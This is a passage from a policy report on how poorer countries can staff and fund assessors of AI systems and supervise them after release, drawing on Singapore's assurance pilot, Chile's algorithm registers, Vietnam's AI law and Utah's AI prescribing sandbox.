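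The results were published on 29 May 2025 with 17 case studies. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance Roundtable* reports more than 100 participants and "hundreds of hours" of work. If that means fewer than 1,000 hours, each pair spent an average of at most about seven working days, far less than the 40 days this reference has assumed for a full assessment. According to EDB, Singapore's economic development agency, the organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. A country with few experts therefore cannot expect to replace them by buying software.

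IMDA then consulted on a voluntary starter kit for testing applications. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, the kit covers four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. The foundation also planned to add the lessons to its free testing tools and had already signed up the first members of a second group. In July 2025 the scheme became a standing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox.

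The pilot shows that a government can bring buyers and testers together within a few months. It is much weaker evidence that a market will follow, because the participants volunteered and no law required them to return. It also did not test the testers' independence, because nobody was deciding whether the applications could stay in use. A poorer country could copy the matching with three or four public systems, ideally pairing each foreign testing firm with a local university so that local people learn the work.

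### Skills or funding

Dias attributes the shortage of assessors in developing countries mainly to a lack of skills, infrastructure and money. She cites costly training, emigration and limited access to computing. About three-quarters of the world's large clusters of AI chips are in the United States, and renting such chips from Google costs from about $500 to $64,000 a month. She recommends investing in higher education, online courses and computing, with help from foreign governments and a planned United Nations fund.

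Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that assessors are scarce because nobody has to buy an assessment, and that "capacity follows funded demand". They estimate that about a dozen institutions provide most of the $350–600 million a year in dedicated funding for AI in developing countries. As far as they know, none of these institutions makes independent evaluation a binding condition of its funding. They want funders to require evaluation, pay for it within each project's budget and, before anyone knows the results, secure the right to publish them.

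SADCAS's experience offers some support for their view. Half of its accreditations are of medical laboratories, largely because health ministries and donors pushed for them. Tanzania, where this happened most, has 101 accredited facilities, while Madagascar has one and Comoros none. SADCAS then gave priority to training medical assessors in the countries with the most accreditations. Darko's account also supports it. She says that Africans already do much of WHO's work of assessing medicines, so the skilled people exist, and WHO pays them to assess.

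But paid demand has not produced enough assessors elsewhere. Europe had a law, rich customers and a fixed deadline, and it still ran short of bodies to assess medical devices and of staff for its AI Office. SADCAS has had customers for 15 years and still cannot find enough assessors who speak French or Portuguese. Galdon Clavell and Magaard themselves write that their audits are cheap because they have done several hundred audits and assessments, which attributes the low price to skill. They also call state capacity the hardest constraint they meet.

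Their proposal also shows how the two shortages interact. Suppose funders set aside 2% of the $350–600 million for evaluation, or $7–12 million a year. This would pay for about 230 to 400 evaluations a year at $30,000 each, compared with fewer than twenty published in the past decade. If each evaluation took 40 days, the work would require 47 to 80 full-time assessors. The countries concerned have few such assessors, so most of the money would at first go to firms in Europe and North America.

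Conditions on funding also do not cover a private bank that buys credit-scoring software with its own money. And a funder may not welcome bad findings, because it wants its projects to succeed. An international institution financed the child-welfare model that Eticas audited and prompted the audit, yet the report was never published. Some examinations need no funder. In 2022 a court in Buenos Aires ordered technical examinations of the city's face-recognition system. They showed that users had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list of fugitives, although the law restricted the system to that list.

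The two papers' positions are closer than their slogans imply. Dias also names regulation as a main driver of demand and says that market incentives have been too weak. The evidence suggests that paying for real assessments brings people in fairly quickly when they already have a related trade, as laboratory scientists in Tanzania did, but does little where that trade is missing. A funder or ministry should therefore commission the assessments and require the foreign firm to work with local trainees on each one. Training people before there is work for them is riskier, because the best of them can leave.

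#### What governments spend

Dias reports initial allocations for AI trust and safety of about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil. She lists funding for AI safety institutes of $82 million in the United States, $65 million in Britain, $51 million in the EU and $36.5 million in Canada. She published these figures in February 2026, but the British one comes from an October 2024 article and the American one from a budget request. The Canadian figure covers five years, or about $7 million a year, so the gap between rich and poor countries is less consistent than the totals make it look.

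India and Brazil had money for AI in general. India approved about $1.25 billion for its national AI mission, so $2 million is less than 0.2% of that. Brazil plans to spend $4.25 billion by 2028, and less than 0.5% will go to oversight and governance, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard. These shares reflect priorities, and they support the argument about funding. Many smaller countries have no such budget to reallocate, but a team that examines triage tools and benefits software costs far less than the institutes in rich countries, most of which concentrate on frontier models.

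### A first team of five

A regulator with no assessors can begin with a leader, an engineer, a statistician, a lawyer and a coordinator. The leader should come from an existing inspectorate, such as the one for medicines, because the team will need someone who has refused an approval before. The coordinator keeps a list of clinicians, teachers, social workers and speakers of local languages, and hires them by the day to help assess the systems they understand.

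The amounts below are invented, for a country where a good engineer in a private company earns about $45,000 a year.

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Leader | $40,000 |
| Machine-learning engineer | $45,000 |
| Statistician | $35,000 |
| Lawyer | $30,000 |
| Coordinator | $25,000 |
| Outside experts, 200 days at $100 | $20,000 |
| Foreign mentors, 50 days at $1,500 | $75,000 |
| Computing, access to models and travel | $30,000 |
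| Total | $300,000 |

The engineer earns more than the leader, which many civil services forbid. If the ministry cannot make an exception, it can employ the engineer through a university or a public company. It should also fund the team from the state budget for the first three years, because fees will be low at first and may arrive late, and a team that depends on them has a reason to prefer quick, simple cases.

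Formal credentials are a poor way to choose assessors because hardly anyone has them. Dias warns that very demanding professional standards can drive assessors in developing countries out of business, since many of them enter the field by unusual routes. The regulator can test candidates more fairly by giving each one a small system with known faults and two days to find them.

#### Training on real cases

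Assessors need further training after a course. AI Safety Asia, a non-profit group, trained Indonesian officials in programmes of two and four days, according to Dias. That is enough for a director who has to read an assessment, but not for the person who carries it out. SADCAS follows its courses with mentoring. The trainee attends a briefing before an assessment, shadows an experienced assessor, discusses the work afterwards and is then evaluated for competence.

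Training assessors takes time, and some people drop out or wait. SADCAS trained about 80 people in 2024/25 and registered 35 to 40 assessors, some of whom had probably trained earlier. Its report also lists 48 people who took courses in early 2022 as still under mentoring three years later, although that passage may be out of date. A regulator that needs five assessors should therefore invite eight or ten people to the training, including staff from hospitals, universities and other regulators who may later join or help.

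Secondments can work in both directions. A bank might lend the regulator an engineer for a year, as long as the engineer does not work on the bank's own systems or those of its competitors. In the second year, the regulator can send its statistician to a foreign assessor for three months. The host may offer the statistician a job, so the regulator should ask the statistician to promise to return for two years or repay the training costs.

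#### Keeping the team together

If each of the five team members has a 25% chance of leaving in a given year, the chance that all of them stay is 24%. The regulator should expect to replace at least one person a year and should never let a task depend on a single member. The Caribbean medicines office fell behind as soon as its only full-time post became vacant. The engineer and the statistician should each learn enough of the other's work to rerun a test, and the team should store its test code and notes where a successor can find them.

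Besides pay, a public team can offer engineers reasons to stay, such as problems they would not meet at a bank and the right to teach and to publish under their own names. Some will still leave. If they join a local hospital or software company, the country keeps their skills, and the regulator can hire them back by the day to assess systems in which they have no stake.

#### When to take over from foreign assessors

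WHO grades national medicines regulators on a scale that an AI team can adapt. It examines functions such as approval, inspection, laboratory testing and safety monitoring, and places each regulator at one of four maturity levels. The weakest function determines the overall level, so a good laboratory cannot make up for missing inspectors. Darko plans to build the African Medicines Agency's work on countries at level 3, the second highest. In the table below, the middle column paraphrases WHO and the last column is a suggestion for AI.

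| Level | Medicines regulator | AI team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Has some elements of a regulatory system | Checks documents, compares populations and records incidents, while foreign assessors do the testing |
| 2 | Performs some essential functions in part | Tests systems together with foreign mentors, who remain responsible for the findings |
| 3 | Is stable and works well as a whole | Leads assessments of certain types of system, with outside rechecks of a sample |
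| 4 | Performs at an advanced level and keeps improving | Trains other countries' assessors, whose regulators rely on its reports |

A team might spend its first year at level 1 and its second and third at level 2. It should move up separately for each type of system. A team that has examined six triage tools may be ready to lead the assessment of a seventh but still need help with face recognition systems.

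WHO's scale depends heavily on whether procedures exist and whether staff follow them, and an AI team could score well on a similar scale without being able to find a fault. A regulator should therefore decide whether to replace foreign assessors by testing how well the local team finds faults. It can have the team and a foreign assessor examine the same system separately and compare their findings, or ask a mentor to hide known faults in a test copy. If the team finds nine out of ten hidden faults, its true detection rate could be anywhere from about 56% to almost 100%. If it finds 27 out of 30, the range narrows to between 73% and 98%. Thirty faults, spread over several systems, are a reasonable minimum before the team works alone on software that can injure people.

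Other signs that a team is ready come from its ordinary work. It can finish a report that a mentor does not need to rewrite, and at least two people can do each part of the testing. It has also rejected or restricted a system that a ministry or large company wanted, and the decision survived an appeal. Until then, a foreign assessor should still make the final decision on systems that could kill someone.

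The regulator should repeat the hidden-fault test every year and whenever a key team member leaves. If the engineer and the statistician resign in the same month, the team returns to level 1 for testing, and foreign assessors should take over again until the replacements pass the test.

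## Supervising systems after release with few inspectors

A regulator that approves systems before release has to examine all of them, including the many that would never cause trouble. After release, a regulator can inspect a few and leave much of the search for problems to nurses, patients and suppliers. In the invented country, full assessments of the 50 new systems would take 2,000 days a year, while 30 inspections of ten days each would take 300. Inspectors also have better evidence by then, because hospitals have used the triage tool on real patients and know what happened to them.

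For some of those patients, the inspection comes too late. If the tool handles 500 patients a day and dangerously delays care for one in 2,000, it harms someone about every four days, or roughly 45 people before an inspection at six months. A system that can kill people or separate families therefore needs its main test before release. Financial losses are easier to put right, though repaying a wrongly stopped benefit does not restore a home the family lost in the meantime.

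Checks after release also work badly when victims cannot see the harm. A job applicant who never gets an interview doesn't know that software gave her a low score, so she doesn't complain. Unless the regulator itself tests such a system, the fault may last for years.

Supervision tools differ widely in how many staff they need. A public register needs the fewest, while a contested suspension can occupy several people for weeks.

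### Public registers and Chile's results

A public register lists the AI systems in use, what each one does and who is responsible for it. Agencies and companies write the entries, so the regulator mainly has to run a website and look for gaps. Gutiérrez (2026) counts 83 registers of public algorithms worldwide, 75 of them active.

In Chile, officials have checked whether public bodies publish this information. Hermosilla (2026), in *Transparencia algorítmica y derecho de acceso a la información*, reports that in 2021 researchers found no information on the institutions' own websites for 80% of the systems they had identified. OECD OPSI, an observatory of public-sector innovation, describes a plan to make more than a thousand agencies report their algorithms. But in 2025 the Transparency Council, which oversees access to public information, was still relying on recommendations.

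That September, the council sent information requests to 18 institutions that seemed likely to use automated systems, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *CPLT detecta brechas de información en sistemas automatizados y semiautomatizados del Estado* (2026). Ten replied that they used them, for work such as pensions, medical leave and school admissions. Six of those ten had no section about these systems on their websites. The council also looked at ten other bodies that had such a section. Three had published information as recommended, and seven declared that they had no such systems.

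Checking only the websites' special sections would have missed at least six of the ten institutions that admitted using automated systems. The council found them by sending 18 requests, which a regulator with one official could also do. A declaration of "none" is also useful, because the agency will have to explain it if a system turns up later.

In Chile, a register could also be checked against outside counts of AI systems in public bodies. Researchers found 92 in 2021 and 117 in 2024, according to *Informe nacional de Chile*.

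### Local representatives

When a foreign supplier has no staff in the country, a local representative gives inspectors someone to question. Tilleke & Gibbins point out that Vietnam's decree does not make clear how the duty to have a representative applies to services sold across borders.

Some representatives will be law firms that only forward letters. The regulator can identify them by asking each representative a simple question every year, such as which version of the triage tool a certain hospital is running, with an answer due in two working days. The supplier should also give its representative the authority to accept legal orders and have the system switched off.

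### Incident reports

Incident reports let a regulator learn from harm it did not witness. Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025*, in the translation published by LuatVietnam (2025), defines a serious incident as one that causes, or is likely to cause, significant damage, so some near misses count. When one occurs, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. Organisations that use the system must also record and report the incident.

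Tilleke & Gibbins read Vietnam's Decree 142 as requiring a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for other serious ones, with a follow-up within 15 days. MLex (2026) reads it as allowing 72 hours for all serious incidents and five working days for the rest. A hospital that reports every serious incident within 72 hours meets the first-report deadline for them under either reading.

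According to MLex, the 72-hour reporting period starts at discovery, so a company that never looks for errors may never have to report one. Staff may also blame themselves or the patient for the tool's errors. For example, if nurses recognise one in five of the tool's serious errors and report one in ten of those, the regulator will receive two reports for every 100 serious errors. If a busy hospital reports nothing all year, an inspector should ask how its staff would notice a mistake by the tool.

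Reports help only if someone reads them, and the Medicare warning showed how easily one can sit in the wrong inbox. An assessor who spends an hour on each of 200 reports a year needs 25 working days. Without that time, five hospitals could report the same fault and nobody would connect the reports.

### Complaints

Complaints take longer to handle because many concern slow websites or rude clerks, and someone has to find the ones about software. People also need to know that software affected them and where to complain. In the US state of Utah, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* directs patients to send general concerns about an AI trial to that office, complaints about a practitioner to the licensing division, and complaints about deceptive business practices to a third body. A patient harmed by an app's prescription could reasonably choose any of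 the three. A small country could take complaints at the same address as incident reports and have officials forward them to the right body.

Under Vietnam's law, the authorities inspect low-risk systems mainly after incidents or complaints. The triage tool would apparently count as low-risk, because it is not on the high-risk list and the nurses know they are using software. But patients in the waiting room cannot see where the tool ranked them, so those it harms would have little reason to make the complaints that Vietnam would rely on.

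### Conditions in government contracts

A ministry can write supervision into its contracts, so that its purchasing officials do much of the supervising. Indice Latam's *Ethical Algorithms* describes a Chilean project of the same name that has tried to make bias reviews part of public AI purchases. A contract for the triage tool could also require the supplier to keep logs, announce updates and give inspectors a test account. The ministry could withhold the last 10% of the price until the tool appears in the public register, which would fill some of the gaps that Chile found.

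Such clauses fail when officials file the supplier's papers without reading them, or when a hospital depends on the tool too heavily to risk enforcing the contract. They also don't cover free software used without a government contract, such as a chatbot that a doctor asks for advice on her own phone.

### Random inspections

If 10% of systems break a rule, a single random inspection has a 90% chance of picking one that complies. The chance that 29 inspections in a row all do so is 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%, so the regulator has about a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. This assumes that an inspector who visits a system in breach always notices. In general:

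- Chance of finding at least one breach = 1 − (1 − breach rate × detection rate)ⁿ, where n is the number of inspections

| Chance that an inspection detects a breach | Inspections needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|
| 100% | 29 |
| 80% | 36 |
| 50% | 59 |
| 30% | 99 |

The numbers are slightly lower in a small country. If exactly 20 of 200 systems break the rule, 27 perfect inspections are enough.

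Quick inspections can be the better choice even if they miss more breaches. If one in ten systems is in breach, a regulator that inspects systems at random might want a 95% chance of finding at least one breach. With a ten-day inspection that detects 80% of breaches, the regulator needs 36 inspections, or 360 days. With a three-day inspection that detects half, the regulator needs 59, or 177 days. But if inspectors spend the three days reading documents and detect only one breach in ten, the regulator needs 299, or 897 days.

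An inspector who finds one breach has proved that the problem exists but has learned little about how common it is. If 29 error-free inspections find three breaches, the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 27%.

Random inspections also miss any system that isn't on the list the regulator samples from. If Chile's council had drawn its sample from the special website sections, it could not have picked six of the ten institutions.

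#### Random or complaint-led

Suppose 20 of the invented country's 200 systems break the rule. People complain about 30 systems, 12 of which break it, and the regulator has time for 30 inspections. Assume an inspection never misses a breach.

| | Random | Complaint-led |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches found | About 3 | 12 |
| Share of inspected systems in breach | About 10% | 40% |
| Chance of a visit to a faulty system without complaints | 15% | 0% |

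Inspecting systems that have drawn complaints finds four times as many breaches, so it is the better way to stop known harm. But a minister who took the 40% breach rate among those systems as the national rate would overestimate it fourfold. If inspectors followed only complaints, the eight faulty systems that nobody complained about would also stay in use.

The regulator could use 20 inspections to follow up complaints and ten to check systems chosen at random from the other 170. It would find about eight of the breaches people complained about. It would also have a 39% chance of finding at least one of the eight hidden breaches in the first year, and a 77% chance over three years if nothing else changed. For software whose victims cannot see the harm, the regulator should choose a larger share of its inspections at random.

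#### Vietnam's inspection rules

Vietnam supervises AI systems differently depending on their risk. The authorities inspect high-risk systems periodically or when they see signs of a violation. They supervise medium-risk systems, whose users may not realise they are dealing with AI, through reports, sample testing or independent assessments.

The law does not set the interval between inspections or the size of the samples, and the number of inspectors Vietnam needs depends on both. If Vietnam had 300 high-risk systems and inspected each every three years, with ten days per visit, the work would take 1,000 days a year, or five full-time inspectors.

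Inspectors can demand technical files, logs and training data. The law protects trade secrets such as source code when a provider explains its system, but an inspector can run test cases through a triage tool without seeing the code. The authorities must also publish their conclusions and penalties, with some exceptions for secrecy, so anyone will be able to count the inspections.

### Suspension

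Vietnam's authorities can demand that a company suspend, recall or reassess a system after a serious incident. The company may contest the demand, so the regulator needs evidence that will hold up on appeal. Preparing that evidence may take up most of an assessor's and a lawyer's time for a month.

A regulator may also avoid suspending a system because the hospital has no other way to work. The hospital should keep a manual procedure and practise it, perhaps for one morning every three months. A partial suspension does less damage. In Utah's trials, a severe injury or a critical system failure pauses the AI's power to act alone, and physicians go back to reviewing every case. Companies must report such events within 24 hours. They accept these terms before the trial starts, so there is less to dispute later.

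### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Staged release limits how many people a new system can harm while the regulator learns how it behaves. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a one-year pilot in which an app from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. The app asks questions, scans the patient's face and chooses from a short list of creams and gels. It cannot prescribe pills, and it must turn away pregnant patients and severe cases or refer them to a physician.

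| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Every prescription, before the patient receives it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | Every case, afterwards |
| 3 | Later patients | A regular sample |

Accounts of the physician reviews in Utah's AI prescribing pilot differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. Utah's AI office requires two physicians in the first stage, weekly reviews in the second and monthly checks of at least 10% of cases in the third. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), which draws on the company's blog, largely matches the state's account and adds that physicians will review every side effect and every case the app refers to them.

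According to ABC News, the first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, the app needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. Utah's AI office also requires that the app never miss a "hard stop", a condition such as pregnancy that should block a prescription.

A draft Utah law of 24 November would count review as meaningful only if a licensed clinician checks what the AI produced for each patient before that patient receives it (Nonalgorithmic, *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement*, 2026). Only the first stage of Utah's pilot meets that definition.

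#### What to require before the next stage

Utah's 95% threshold is not demanding. Nolla Health said before the pilot that clinicians already agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. Another Utah pilot, in which a chatbot renews psychiatric prescriptions, requires more than 98% agreement on 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Renewing a prescription is a simpler decision than choosing a treatment, which may justify some of the difference.

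The physicians who check the app may have an interest in the result. Nolla Health's chief medical adviser is on the team that oversees the pilot. Utah says it verifies key figures and that outside auditors examine the decision logs, both necessary precautions.

Before it lets a company move to the next stage, a regulator should require:

- **Independent judgements.** Physicians should record their own decision before they see the system's. The regulator should recheck some cases where the two agreed, because both can be wrong.
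- **Enough cases of each kind.** Utah changed an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic renews prescriptions, so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions before it can advance. Previously 250 in total were enough.
- **Invented dangerous cases.** If only three of the first 100 patients are pregnant, an app that misses 30% of pregnancies has a 34% chance of missing none. Sixty invented cases without a miss would put the true rate below about 5%, at least for cases like those.
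- **Time to see results.** Acne treatments often take two or three months to work, so four weeks can show whether physicians agree with a prescription but not whether it helped.
- **An unchanged version.** An update halfway through a stage should restart the count of cases.

If none of the first 500 patients suffers a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 60 people in 10,000.

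Sampling is even weaker in the third stage. Suppose the app issues 500 prescriptions a month and makes a dangerous error in one of every 1,000. It will make about six such errors in a year, and a 10% sample of prescriptions has a 53% chance of missing all six. Reviewing every reported side effect is therefore essential, and the regulator should send the system back to the previous stage if a review finds a serious error.

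### What regulatory sandboxes cost

The acne pilot runs in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial under relaxed rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) gives the company 12 months of relief from specified state rules. The company may not claim that the state endorses its product or use its terms of service to escape liability for harm.

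Physicians' reviews are a small part of the work. At five minutes per review, having two physicians review each of the first 100 patients and one review each of another 500 would take about seven working days of physicians' time, which the company can pay for. The regulator's work takes much longer. Utah's officials screen each application, consult outside clinicians and the medical board's working group, and usually go through several rounds of changes. They then receive monthly and quarterly reports and audit the company.

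Utah does not appear to have published the staff hours. The following estimate uses invented figures for one trial lasting a year.

| Regulator's work | Days |
|---|---|
| Reviewing the application with outside experts | 15 |
| Three rounds of changes and a written agreement | 14 |
| Reading 12 monthly and four quarterly reports | 16 |
| Checking the company's figures and deciding on two changes of stage | 15 |
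| Final report | 5 |
| Total | 65 |

Supervising one such trial takes more than the 40 days assumed for a full assessment. Five trials a year would take up nearly all of the 380 spare days that six assessors have between them.

Skipping consultation to save time can cause problems later. Utah's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic pilot only after the state had agreed to it (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In April 2026 the board strongly recommended suspending the pilot (Hooper Lundy, *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*). Eleven of its 14 members signed the letter making that recommendation (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the state's AI office.

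A sandbox can relax only the rules its operators control. Sara Gerke, a law professor, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs federal approval. An AI ministry elsewhere would likewise need the health regulator's consent to relax prescription rules.

In Vietnam, the authorities may use sandbox results to recognise a conformity assessment or reduce a company's duties, so a sandbox trial could save some later work. That is reasonable if the trial tested the same requirements as the assessment on enough people. If it only showed that customers liked the product, the system still needs an assessment.

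A sandbox is worth running when an existing rule blocks a useful system and the results will help the regulator decide on several similar ones. If no rule blocks the system, a health ministry can write the stages into an ordinary purchase contract. It could start the triage tool in one hospital, with nurses ranking every patient before they see the tool's advice, and pay for a second hospital only after an assessor has checked the results.
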